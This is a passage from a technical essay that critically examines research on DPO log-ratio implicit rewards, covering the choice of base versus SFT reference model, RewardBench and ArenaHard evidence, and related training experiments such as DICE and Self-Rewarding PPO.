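Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the exception: it has the highest ArenaHard score in the Llama family, but its log-ratios rank answers less accurately than its wide alignment gaps would predict. Xu and colleagues suggest that the score probably reflects more intensive supervised training rather than better alignment with human preferences.

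That may well be true, but it creates a problem for the hypothesis. If supervised training can raise a model's ArenaHard score without making it better aligned, then a difference in ArenaHard scores doesn't reliably measure an alignment gap for any model. There are also other possible explanations. Meta trained Instruct with its own data and methods, while the other tuned Llama models come from a single research project that started from a shared SFT model. Instruct is therefore the only tuned model in the Llama grid without a matching SFT denominator, and the log-ratio between it and the other post-trained Llama models includes every difference between the two post-training recipes.

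The exception matters more than one model out of 21 normally would. Most of the grid consists of research checkpoints that had one short round of preference tuning, but the chat models people download have usually had long, multi-stage post-training. They are therefore more like Instruct than like the models that fit the trend.

### Half the points mirror the other half

The only natural way to get the plot's 221 pairs from ten Llama models and eleven Mistral models is 10² + 11², which counts every ordered pair within each family and also pairs each model with itself. Counting each pair of different models once, regardless of order, would give 45 Llama pairs and 55 Mistral pairs, for a total of 100. The rest of this subsection is inferred from the count of 221.

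The 21 self-pairs contain no information. A model divided by itself gives every answer a log-ratio of zero, so every comparison is a tie.

The other 200 points come from 100 pairs of models, each plotted twice, once in each order. Swapping the numerator and denominator flips the sign of every reward, so each item the pair got right becomes wrong and vice versa. If a pair has a gap of +10 and an accuracy of 70%, the swapped pair must have a gap of −10 and an accuracy of 30%, which can be worked out without running a model.

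This makes the average accuracy at a gap of zero 50% by construction (if ties count as half right), and any straight line fitted to all the points has to pass through that spot. The finding that accuracy is near 50% at zero gap is therefore less impressive than it sounds. It is still somewhat informative, because two models with equal ArenaHard scores could in principle give 75% in one direction and 25% in the other, and Xu and colleagues report that close pairs were generally noisy. But most of the close pairs were tuned from the same SFT model, so the preferences they share should cancel anyway.

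The mirroring also inflates the correlation. Based on the scores in the first table, the 99 pairs with a positive gap have an average gap of 6.8 points. To illustrate with invented accuracies, suppose these pairs average 65% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and accuracy is unrelated to the size of the gap. The correlation among these pairs is then zero, but including their mirror images, which average 35% at negative gaps, raises it to about 0.70. If the correlation among positive gaps were 0.5, the correlation across the full plot would be about 0.84.

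So a strong correlation in the full plot shows mainly that the better-scoring model belongs in the numerator, where most people would have put it anyway. Someone choosing a denominator needs to know whether a gap of 15 gives better ranking accuracy than a gap of 5, and only the positive half of the plot shows that.

### What remains among positive gaps

Xu and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't give a coefficient for the whole plot or for its positive half. The individual results they describe fit a threshold at least as well as a steady rise in accuracy. The Mistral R-DPO model ranked answers well with denominators 2.4 to 9.9 points behind it. Almost every tuned numerator worked with a base or SFT denominator, and the smallest of those gaps was 2.5 points, between the Llama CPO model and its SFT model. The Llama model with the widest gaps is the exception to the trend.

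I'd guess from this that accuracy rises quickly over the first few points and then mostly levels off, though the ladder's second Llama round is some evidence against that.

Even a clear correlation among positive gaps would be hard to interpret, because the gap tends to be larger when only one of the two models has had preference tuning. In 34 of the 100 distinct pairs, one model has had preference tuning and the other is a base or SFT model, and the average gap is 10.7 points. In another 64 pairs, both models have had preference tuning, and the average gap is 4.7 points. A simple rule, such as pairing a preference-tuned model with a base or SFT model, would produce much the same plot even if ArenaHard played no role.

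The two rules disagree about some pairs. The Llama SimPO model is 14.5 points ahead of the Llama CPO model, but both are preference-tuned. The CPO model is only 2.5 points ahead of the SFT model, but those two differ mainly in preference tuning. The strong-over-weak hypothesis therefore predicts a better reward from the SimPO/CPO pair, while the simpler rule predicts a better one from the CPO/SFT pair. Xu and colleagues don't discuss such comparisons, which would be the best way to tell whether the gap itself matters.

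The data also contain far fewer than 221, or even 100, independent points. Each Mistral reward is either a log-ratio between the base model and one of the ten other Mistral models, or the difference between two of those log-ratios. All 55 Mistral rewards therefore come from ten log-ratios, and all 45 Llama rewards come from nine. If one model has a quirk, such as a tendency to write very long answers, it affects every pair that includes that model.

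### ArenaHard as a measure of alignment

The horizontal axis also has problems, starting with the base models. Xu and colleagues list both at exactly 0.0 on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2 but don't describe a run that produced these scores, and four exact zeros look more like a convention than a measurement. The true scores are probably close to zero, since a base model often fails to answer a chat prompt. But then the score mostly reflects whether a model behaves like a chatbot, and two very different base models would both get zero.

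Win rates are also compressed near the bottom of the scale. In the grid, the Mistral SFT model is 1.3 points above its base model, the DPO model is 9.1 points above the SFT model, and the SimPO model is 6.2 points above the DPO model. Supervised fine-tuning is the smallest of these steps, although it turned a text predictor into an assistant. Measuring the steps in log-odds, the scale that the Bradley–Terry model uses, is also defensible and makes supervised fine-tuning the largest. That step becomes infinite because the base model has no wins, while the step from SFT to DPO becomes 2.2 and the step from DPO to SimPO only 0.5.

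With the numerator fixed, switching the denominator from the SFT model to the base model widens the alignment gap by only 1.3 points for Mistral and 3.3 for Llama, so the strong-over-weak hypothesis predicts a slight improvement at most. But the switch also adds the log-ratio of the entire supervised stage to the reward. This is the largest difference between the two denominators, and the gap barely reflects it. In the invented refusal example, it was enough to reverse the ranking.

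Some of the scores are also unreliable. Xu and colleagues list the same Mistral SFT checkpoint at 6.2 in the ladder and 1.3 in the grid. The team that released most of the grid's models reports 1.3 as its ArenaHard score and 6.2 as its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, so the ladder's figure was probably copied from the wrong column. The same seems to have happened with the Llama SimPO model, whose listed ArenaHard score of 20.3 matches its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate. The team reports 23.4 on ArenaHard, which would put the model ahead of Meta's Instruct model. For the Mistral R-DPO model, the team reports 8.0 instead of 9.9, which would shrink its lead over the IPO model from 2.4 points to 0.5.

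These errors don't change any RewardBench accuracies, and moving three data points slightly wouldn't destroy a strong trend. But they make it risky to draw conclusions from small gaps, as does sampling error. ArenaHard has 500 prompts, so a win rate of 7% has a standard error of roughly one percentage point. Five of the eleven Mistral models score between 6.9% and 7.5%, so their order could easily change if someone ran the benchmark again.

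Another benchmark could give very different gaps. Between the first and third DPO rounds, Llama gained 25.3 points on ArenaHard and Mistral gained only 4.2. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, Chen and colleagues measured gains of 9.4 and 8.0 over the same rounds. Llama's average answer on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 2,201 to 2,427 characters between the second and third rounds. The ArenaHard scores aren't corrected for length, so longer answers may account for part of the apparent alignment gap between the Llama checkpoints.

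Finally, ArenaHard gives a single overall score, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't confirm that the numerator is better on every dimension. A model could raise its score by writing better code while getting worse at refusing dangerous requests, and the gap would still widen. Safety makes up a quarter of the RewardBench average, so such a pair could have a wide gap but mediocre accuracy.

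### RewardBench as a measure of the reward

The vertical axis, RewardBench accuracy, is more reliable than the horizontal one, though it doesn't exactly measure how useful a reward is. *Poolwise* (2026) compared nine scoring models by using them to select answers across different prompts. The model with the highest RewardBench accuracy selected answers that were 0.04 to 0.09 points less helpful, on a scale from 0 to 4, than the best model's selections. This small loss suggests that RewardBench is good enough for weeding out bad rewards but not for choosing between two good ones.

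Style is a more serious concern for log-ratios. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs designed to separate subtle differences in content from differences in style. Even leading models struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer. DPO models did better than conventional reward models with a classifier on top, which is encouraging for log-ratios in general.

But if RewardBench's better answers look more like chatbot output than its worse ones, part of the base model's advantage could come from detecting the style taught by supervised fine-tuning. The grid has no control for style, so it can't rule this out.

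### What a better test would look like

Nobody appears to have published a replication or critique of the grid. A replication would need no training and fairly little computing power. RewardBench's four main sections contain 2,985 items with two answers each, so the 21 models would have to score about 125,000 answers in total. The rewards for every model pair could then be calculated by subtraction.

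A new version of the test could drop the self-pairs and mirror images, compare denominators while holding the numerator fixed, and report each RewardBench section separately. Including recent chat models with long post-training would help show whether Meta's Instruct model is a rare exception or typical. Xu and colleagues ran one small comparison with a fixed numerator, using a set of Mistral models called Hermes. The SFT model was a better denominator than the base model, even though the base model had a lower ArenaHard score.

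## When the supervised model beats the base model as denominator

In the Hermes comparison, the numerator is Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO, the SFT model is OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, and the base model is Mistral-7B. Xu and colleagues scored all three possible pairs on RewardBench:

| Numerator/denominator | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO/SFT | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
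| DPO/base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| SFT/base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |

DPO/base has the widest alignment gap of the three pairs, but it comes about five points behind DPO/SFT. (The overall score of 71.9 is probably a copying slip. The four sections average 72.6, and 71.9 is also the Reasoning score.)

Safety accounts for the whole net loss. Switching the denominator from the SFT model to the base model lowers the score by 19.6 points on Safety and about 2 points each on Chat and Reasoning, but raises it by 5.1 points on Chat Hard. Without Safety, the base denominator has a slightly higher average, 75.8 to 75.5.

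### What supervised training adds to the ratio

The DPO/base reward is the sum of the other two, so the last row of the table measures what is added by switching the denominator from the supervised model to the base model. On Safety, the added term alone picks the right answer 52.8% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Adding the near-random SFT/base term would do little damage if the term were small, so it must be large. A rough model assumes that each reward's margin between the chosen and rejected answers is normally distributed across items, and that the DPO/SFT and SFT/base margins are independent. The model fits the Safety scores if the SFT/base margins vary about 3.4 times as widely as the DPO/SFT margins. The same ratio predicts the other three DPO/base scores to within about three points. This ratio is plausible, since supervised fine-tuning usually changes a model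 more than DPO does.

It is less clear why the supervised stage contributed so little on Safety. In Lambert and colleagues' benchmark, 490 of the 740 Safety items call for a refusal and the rest for an answer. A rule that always preferred the refusal would get about 66% right, better than either reward with a base denominator.

A score near 50% can also reflect a strong bias. The DPO model zephyr-7b-gemma scores 52.9 on Safety. It ranks responses correctly for 92.4% of the harmless prompts but only 25.0% of the dangerous ones, because it favours compliance in almost all cases. OpenHermes may have learned a similar bias from its demonstrations, which would make it a real case of the invented refusal example. This is a guess, because Xu and colleagues don't split the Safety score.

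In about half of Chat Hard's items, the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt, and it often looks as polished as the correct one. Preference tuning seems to prepare models poorly for such items. On one subset of them, where GPT-4 wrote the similar prompts, the DPO model tulu-2-dpo-13b gets 25% right and zephyr-7b-gemma gets 17.4%. Supervised fine-tuning may help more, because it teaches a model to answer the question it was asked, as in Mitchell and colleagues' Yo-Yo Ma example.

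Length could also explain the pattern. Shamima reports in *Exploring DPO's Implicit Reward* that always picking the longer answer gets 80.4% on Chat but only 29.4% on Chat Hard. If preference tuning made the Hermes numerator favour long answers, that would explain why the DPO/SFT reward does well on Chat and badly on Chat Hard.

The Chat Hard result is also less certain than the Safety result, where the difference is far too large to be sampling noise. Chat Hard has 456 items, so a lead of 5.1 points is 23 items, and each score has a standard error of more than 2 points. The two base-denominator rewards also have exactly the same Chat Hard score, which could be a coincidence or another copying error.

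### How much one triple can show

One counterexample refutes the claim that a wider gap always gives a better reward, but it doesn't show that the SFT model is usually the better denominator. That depends on the demonstrations, and in the repeated-DPO ladder the base model was better.

The prompt also has a large effect on the score. When Xu and colleagues put one generic sentence, "You are a helpful AI assistant", in front of the questions, the DPO/SFT score on Reasoning rose from 73.8 to 87.8. That rise is about seven times the difference between the two denominators on Reasoning. When a third model chose the domain and both models received instructions and examples for it, DPO/SFT reached 82.6 overall. They don't report DPO/base with any of these prompts. A base model has no training as an assistant, so a system prompt could affect its probabilities differently, which might change how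 the two denominators compare.

Another experiment in the same paper is probably stronger evidence against using the gap alone. The numerator and denominator are the same Hermes model, but only the numerator is given a set of safety instructions. The reward is the increase in an answer's log-probability when the instructions are present. It scores 82.3 on Safety, level with the DPO/SFT reward, even though there is no gap in training between the numerator and denominator. On the other sections, which the instructions don't cover, it scores only 50 to 58.

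The kind of difference between the two models seems to matter more than its size. In the Hermes triple, preference tuning usefully changed how the model treats dangerous requests, while supervised fine-tuning mostly didn't. ArenaHard's single overall score can't predict this.

### Earlier tests of the matched reference

In 2024, before anyone had compared base and SFT denominators systematically, researchers were asking whether a DPO model needed its reference model at all when used as a judge. Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models on RewardBench twice, once with the reference and once by the numerator's likelihood alone. The last four columns give the change from dropping the reference:

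| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Mean of all 14 | 74.5 | 62.9 | −0.3 | −20.8 | −28.3 | +3.2 |

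Every model got worse overall, by 4.5 to 18 points, and on both Chat Hard and Safety. The Hermes numerator lost more on Safety than any other model. Its Safety score is well below chance without a denominator, 62.8 with the base model as denominator, and 82.4 with the SFT model. For this model at least, the reward's Safety accuracy improves as the denominator gets closer to the numerator's actual starting point.

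The reference model helps little on Reasoning. Most of the code items there pair a correct program with a version that differs by one or two tokens, so the effects of length and vocabulary already cancel, leaving the denominator little to correct.

The three Qwen chat models are unusual because their Chat scores rise by 25 to 36 points when the reference is dropped. According to Lambert and colleagues, Qwen's developers say only that they trained these models with DPO and don't name the reference. A mismatched denominator would explain the increase, but the benchmark doesn't confirm this. When Lambert and colleagues deliberately used a "wrong" reference, a similar but different model, accuracy fell to about chance.

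This result seems to contradict the grid, where many unmatched pairs ranked answers well. But the models in every grid pair came from one family and shared most of their training. Lambert and colleagues don't name their wrong reference. If it was pretrained differently, that difference could have outweighed the effect of preference tuning.

*RM-Bench* made a more controlled comparison using models from the Tulu 2.5 series. For each of four preference datasets, it compared a DPO model with an explicit reward model trained on the same data. An explicit reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score. The DPO models used tulu-2-13b, an SFT model, as their reference.

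| Preference dataset | DPO without reference | Explicit reward model | DPO with SFT reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4 | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| StackExchange | 53.6 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| Nectar | 44.6 | 54.1 | 58.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 57.5 |

In all four rows, the DPO model beats the explicit reward model by 2 to 5 points with its reference and comes last without it. This is good evidence that a matched SFT denominator is useful, but RM-Bench didn't test the base model in its place.

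### Implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar data

Matched pairs do less well in a larger comparison from the same year. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models from three instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and a Mistral-7B SFT model. They trained on one preference dataset at a time, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

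On familiar data, the implicit and explicit rewards were about equally good, with the explicit reward ahead in 52.4% of the experiments. On unfamiliar data, it was ahead in 95.2%. The implicit reward trailed by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. Mistral-7B trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences over assistant replies, is a typical bad case. Its implicit reward scored 70.7% on that dataset, compared with 72.3% for the explicit reward, and 63.2% on the others, compared with 68.1%.

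Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena conversations was an exception. Its implicit reward did slightly better than its explicit reward on two of the five unfamiliar datasets and also scored higher on RewardBench, 60.1 to 56.3. With either of the other two training datasets, the explicit reward scored 6 to 7 points higher on RewardBench.

Lin and colleagues' result conflicts with RM-Bench's, and neither paper establishes why. Lin and colleagues tested more combinations and tuned training settings separately for each kind of reward, so their average is probably more reliable. RM-Bench used larger (13B) models and pairs that differ in subtle errors, which may suit the implicit reward better.

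A year later, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offered an explanation. An explicit reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while the implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of individual tokens. Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other answer. In an explicit model, that answer's reward rises if its representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's, whatever words it uses. In an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the answers share tokens. Raising the probability of one token takes probability away from the alternatives for the same position, so training a model to prefer "Yes, I agree" can lower the reward of "Absolutely".

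One experiment used prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement, with four agreeing and four disagreeing answers. Explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer the agreeing answers, then tested on paraphrases. Both kinds scored 100% on the original wordings. On the paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models almost always preferred the disagreeing answer when the wording changed.

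The same result appeared in milder form on real preference data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a large chat preference dataset, then paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French and Spanish. Explicit rewards did better on the paraphrased and translated answers, while implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

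The second half of that finding is less certain. Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 71.7 on RewardBench's Reasoning section with its implicit reward and 83.0 with the explicit one. When trained on Chatbot Arena instead, it scored 73.6 with the implicit reward and 62.0 with the explicit one. How well implicit rewards handle a new subject seems to depend on the training data, for reasons nobody has explained.

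Razin and colleagues also found that a model can recognise correct answers through its implicit reward without being able to write them. This rules out a popular explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards, that the same model must be able to do both. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but the model behind it could not produce a single valid route. This is possible because the log-ratio measures how much the probability of a correct answer has risen relative to the reference, and that probability can rise a lot while remaining tiny.

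The weakness that Razin and colleagues describe comes from how training moves the numerator's token probabilities, so changing the denominator shouldn't remove it. The weakness is a reason to expect less from log-ratio rewards in general, but it is little help in choosing between the base and SFT models as denominator.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) attributes some of the problem to the reference model instead. It argues that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes that the ideal trained model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which can fail if the reference strongly favours the rejected answer. This affects what the trained model writes much more than how its log-ratio ranks answers. Suppose the reference gives the worse answer a log-probability 20 higher than the better one, and training cuts that lead to 10. The model will still write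 the worse answer more often, but the log-ratio is 10 higher for the better answer. The argument therefore supports starting DPO from a good SFT model, but doesn't count against using that model as the denominator afterwards.

Matched pairs also look weak next to recent explicit reward models. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, scored Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO against its SFT reference. The pair averaged 55.4% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for the explicit model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and 61.9% for an older one, InternLM2-7B-Reward. The models were trained on different data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the log-ratio, but it suggests that a matched DPO pair is unlikely to be an adequate substitute for a good explicit reward model for anyone who can run one.

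### An adapter mistake that changes the denominator

People sometimes use the base model as the denominator by accident. Many fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In DPO, the software can then avoid loading a second model by running the same model with the adapter on to get the numerator's probabilities and off to get the denominator's.

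The shortcut is correct only if the frozen weights are those of the SFT model. If the supervised stage was also a LoRA run, its changes may still be in an adapter on top of the base model. Switching the adapter off then removes both the supervised and the preference tuning, leaving the base model. This raises no error, but Shamima warns that it "silently changes every implicit-reward number". The remedy is to merge the supervised adapter into the weights before DPO starts, as Shamima did with a small Qwen model, and to score against the merged checkpoint.

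Before the first DPO step, the numerator and the reference should be the same model, so every answer should have a log-ratio of zero. If the log-ratios vary, the reference is wrong.

With the Hermes models, this mistake would have lowered the Safety score from 82.4 to 62.8, and a researcher could easily have blamed DPO for the drop. However, if the shortcut was also active during training, DPO used the base model as its reference throughout, so the base model is the theoretically correct denominator for that run.

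## Training on the reward: preference labels and reinforcement learning

A log-ratio can rank finished answers well and still be a poor reward to train on. Xu and colleagues trained models on labels from two of the three Hermes ratios, SFT/base and DPO/SFT. They did not train on DPO/base labels, so we can't use their training results to compare base and SFT as denominators under the same numerator.

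### Labelling answers for another model

They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same model generated all 32 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and every reward scored the same stored answers. The top-scoring answer became the preferred one and a randomly chosen answer the rejected one, with a length filter to keep the two similar in length. They trained with SimPO and searched separately for the best settings on each set of labels.

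For comparison, Xu and colleagues also used labels from ArmoRM, an explicit reward model trained on about a million preferences. In some runs, they added instructions and examples to the prompts, as in their RewardBench tests. These additions were for safety, for code and mathematics, or for whichever domain a third model chose ("adaptive").

| Source of labels | RewardBench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Average length (characters) | ArenaHard |
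|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 22.9 | 22.6 | 1,899 | 22.3 |
| SFT/base | 67.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 1,720 | 23.5 |
| SFT/base, adaptive | – | 27.5 | 26.7 | 1,888 | 30.4 |
| DPO/SFT | 77.2 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 2,008 | 34.6 |
| DPO/SFT, safety | 82.5 | 30.0 | 44.7 | 2,850 | 39.4 |
| DPO/SFT, code and maths | 83.0 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 1,853 | 30.4 |
| DPO/SFT, adaptive | 82.6 | 40.7 | 46.1 | 2,229 | 37.4 |
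| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 1,651 | 30.6 |

Training on plain SFT/base labels barely changed the scores, while plain DPO/SFT labels added 17 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on ArenaHard. The model trained on ArmoRM's labels scored far higher than either on AlpacaEval 2 but 4 points below the DPO/SFT model on ArenaHard. That 4-point gap is weak evidence for the log-ratio, because each ArenaHard score has a standard error of about 2 points at these win rates, and the lack of a length correction probably hurt the ArmoRM model, whose answers were the shortest.

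### How much RewardBench accuracy predicted

The three plain rewards rank in the same order on RewardBench and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, but the size of the SFT/base gain is surprising. A reward that orders 67% of pairs correctly should produce useful labels, especially when it is used to pick the best of 32 answers.

By a rough calculation, SFT/base labels should have carried about two-thirds as much signal as DPO/SFT labels, but they produced 2% of the gain that DPO/SFT labels did on AlpacaEval 2 and 10% on ArenaHard. The calculation assumes that reward and true quality follow a joint normal distribution across a model's answers. SFT/base's accuracy of 67.0% then implies a correlation of about 0.51, and the top-scoring answer of 32 would be about 1.05 standard deviations better than average. DPO/SFT's accuracy of 77.2% implies a correlation of 0.75 and a top answer 1.56 standard deviations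 above average.

The most likely explanation is that SFT/base was much less accurate on Llama's answers than on RewardBench. Many RewardBench pairs contrast a good answer with one that is off-topic or plainly weaker. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already learned to answer like an assistant, so its 32 answers to each prompt probably differed little in the qualities that supervised fine-tuning teaches.

Xu and colleagues instead blame the narrow alignment gap between the SFT and base models. But the adaptive run used the same two models, and its labels still raised the ArenaHard score from 23.5 to 30.4, level with ArmoRM's. Perhaps the SFT model follows the added instructions and the base model mostly doesn't, so their ratio favours responses that fit the instructions.

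With the DPO/SFT pair, higher accuracy didn't reliably improve the trained model. The safety instructions raised the pair's RewardBench score by 5.3 points, but the model trained on the resulting labels scored 9.9 points lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and wrote answers that were 42% longer. The code and mathematics instructions also raised accuracy and lowered the trained model's scores on both benchmarks.

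Findings on explicit reward models are also mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy was among the best predictors of results after training, and its benchmark had a 77% correlation with those results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested four reward models from the same lineage as the model being trained. They scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the models trained on them all ended with scores between 59.5 and 60.4.

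These findings give conflicting predictions for the missing DPO/base run. The strong-over-weak hypothesis predicts that DPO/base would produce the best labels of the three pairs, because it has the widest gap. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also suggests that a reward's worst performance may be more informative than its average, and DPO/base's lowest section score on RewardBench is slightly higher than DPO/SFT's (62.8 against 60.5).

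The additive identity suggests the opposite, because DPO/base includes the SFT/base term, which seems to have been close to noise on Llama's answers. If that term also varied 3.4 times as widely as the DPO/SFT term, as the earlier estimate for Safety suggests, it would cut the correlation with quality from 0.75 to about 0.21, making DPO/base labels much worse than DPO/SFT labels. The experiment would need only a subtraction and another round of SimPO training, since the two existing ratios already required scoring every answer with all three models.

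### A model that labels its own answers

The Hermes models scored answers from a different model family. In DICE, the method behind the later checkpoints in the repeated-DPO ladder, a model scores its own answers with its implicit reward. Chen and colleagues start from a DPO model and use DPO/SFT to label the first batch. After training on that batch, they label the second with the new model as the numerator and the original DPO model as the denominator. DICE therefore always uses the denominator recommended in DPO theory.

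On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the first round of DICE raised Zephyr-7B-beta from 12.7 to 19.0 and the Llama-3-8B DPO model from 18.2 to 25.1. When the same models instead graded their own answers in words and were trained on those grades, they reached only 15.4 and 20.3. Another round of DPO on the original UltraFeedback preference data raised Zephyr only to 13.4.

The second round of DICE added much less, 1.7 points for Zephyr and 2.5 for Llama, and Chen and colleagues saw no continuous improvement beyond three iterations. This fits the earlier argument that each new ratio recovers a less reliable reward, but ordinary diminishing returns would produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues didn't try keeping the SFT model as the denominator in every round, which would help separate the two explanations.

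The right denominator wasn't enough even in the first round. Left alone, the implicit reward preferred answers that were on average 1,031 characters longer than the ones it rejected. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for each character:

r(x, y) = β log ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − α · |y|

Here |y| is the answer's length, and a search sets α so that preferred and rejected answers are about equally long on average. When Zephyr trained only on its own labels, it scored 13.3 without the penalty and 18.9 with it. Without the penalty, then, the DPO/SFT reward raised the score by just 0.6 points, about as little as SFT/base labels did for Llama. Doubling the penalty cut the score to 14.4 and shrank the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876.

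Chen and colleagues also checked the labels against GPT-4o on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model with the same starting point and preference data, and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preferences. The choice of pairs favoured the implicit reward, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that a matched pair is especially good at judging its own model's answers. The pairs came from the DICE dataset, which keeps only the answers with the highest and lowest implicit reward after the length penalty. The implicit reward therefore separates these pairs most clearly, and the explicit models had no such advantage. A random sample of Zephyr's answers would have been a fairer test.

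### SFT/base as a reward for reinforcement learning

Self-Rewarding PPO, a method from 2025, uses the ratio that failed as a source of labels. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a base model on demonstrations to get an SFT model.
2. Freeze copies of both and define the reward as log (π_SFT / π_base).
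3. Train the SFT model further with PPO on new prompts. It writes answers, receives the log-ratio of each whole answer as a reward at the final token, and pays a KL penalty with a strength of 0.2 or 0.5.

No preference data enters at any point, so it isn't obvious what the model can learn that it doesn't already know. The closed-form solution from the theory section gives an answer. If the KL penalty is relative to the SFT model, as is usual, the optimal model satisfies

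log (π* / π_base) = (1 + 1/β) · log (π_SFT / π_base) + a term that depends only on the prompt

With β = 0.5, the optimum is three times as far from the base model as the SFT model is, in the same direction. With β = 0.2, it is six times as far. PPO on this reward therefore amplifies whatever supervised fine-tuning changed, including its mistakes. The training stopped well short of this optimum because it used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, at most a tenth of the rates in the SimPO experiment.

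The developers tested the method on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, drawing the PPO prompts from UltraFeedback. They varied how much the supervised data overlapped with those prompts:

- In the minimum-overlap setting, the demonstrations came only from Tulu-v2-mix, a collection of 326,000 examples.
- The medium-overlap setting added 9,000 UltraFeedback prompts with answers written by GPT-4.
- The diminished-overlap setting then diluted those with 40,000 more Tulu examples.

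The next table gives the scores before and after PPO in the first two settings. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and the scores here are for answers with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model and overlap | IFEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
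| Mistral-7B, minimum | 42.5 → 47.6 | 23.9 → 24.3 | 9.0 → 12.5 | 4.6 → 13.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, minimum | 28.4 → 41.5 | 25.7 → 18.3 | 9.5 → 11.9 | 5.0 → 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B, medium | 46.4 → 49.4 | 18.8 → 20.3 | 22.6 → 21.7 | 16.2 → 21.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, medium | 31.5 → 45.4 | 20.3 → 20.1 | 19.7 → 19.2 | 14.3 → 23.5 |

With minimum overlap, Mistral's average over four benchmarks (these three and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics) rose from 29.96 to 32.43. AlpacaEval accounts for about 60% of that gain and IFEval for most of the rest. Extending supervised fine-tuning from two epochs to six lowered the average to 24.22, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain.

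Llama's biggest improvement was on IFEval, where it gained 13 points. Its GPQA score fell by 7.4 points, to well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score that low usually means a model often fails to give its answer in the expected form, so the drop may reflect a change in format more than a loss of knowledge. When Llama answered GPQA without reasoning first, its score barely changed (29.7 to 30.1).

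The developers also ran PPO on Llama with an explicit reward model trained on preferences. This run scored 31.1 on IFEval, 10 points below Self-Rewarding PPO. They give no AlpacaEval score for it, although a preference-trained reward should help most on that benchmark.

They conclude that overlap makes the reward more robust. Mistral's average rose by 3.0 points with medium overlap, 2.5 with minimum overlap and 1.9 with diminished overlap. This order is consistent with their conclusion, but the differences are small, and each setting also started PPO from a different SFT model.

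One result doesn't fit the idea that PPO only amplifies the effects of supervised fine-tuning. In the medium-overlap setting, the 9,000 extra demonstrations contained little mathematics, and Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 37.3 for the base model to 35.2 after fine-tuning. PPO then raised the score to 41.4, when amplifying the earlier change should have lowered it further. Longer answers with more intermediate steps could explain the gain, but the developers didn't test this.

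They also name three conditions for success: the base model must generalise well to unfamiliar prompts (which they doubt small models such as Phi-2 can do), the demonstrations must be of high quality, and supervised fine-tuning must not overfit them. All three follow from the form of the reward, whose only sources of information are the base and fine-tuned models.

### Why rewarding each token failed

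The developers first tried giving every token its own log-ratio as a reward. The model's answers grew longer and longer, and their quality fell. The developers found that almost every token received a non-negative reward, while the token that ends an answer received no distinctive reward.

This follows from a property of the ratio. When PPO begins, the model being trained is identical to the numerator. The average reward for its next token is therefore

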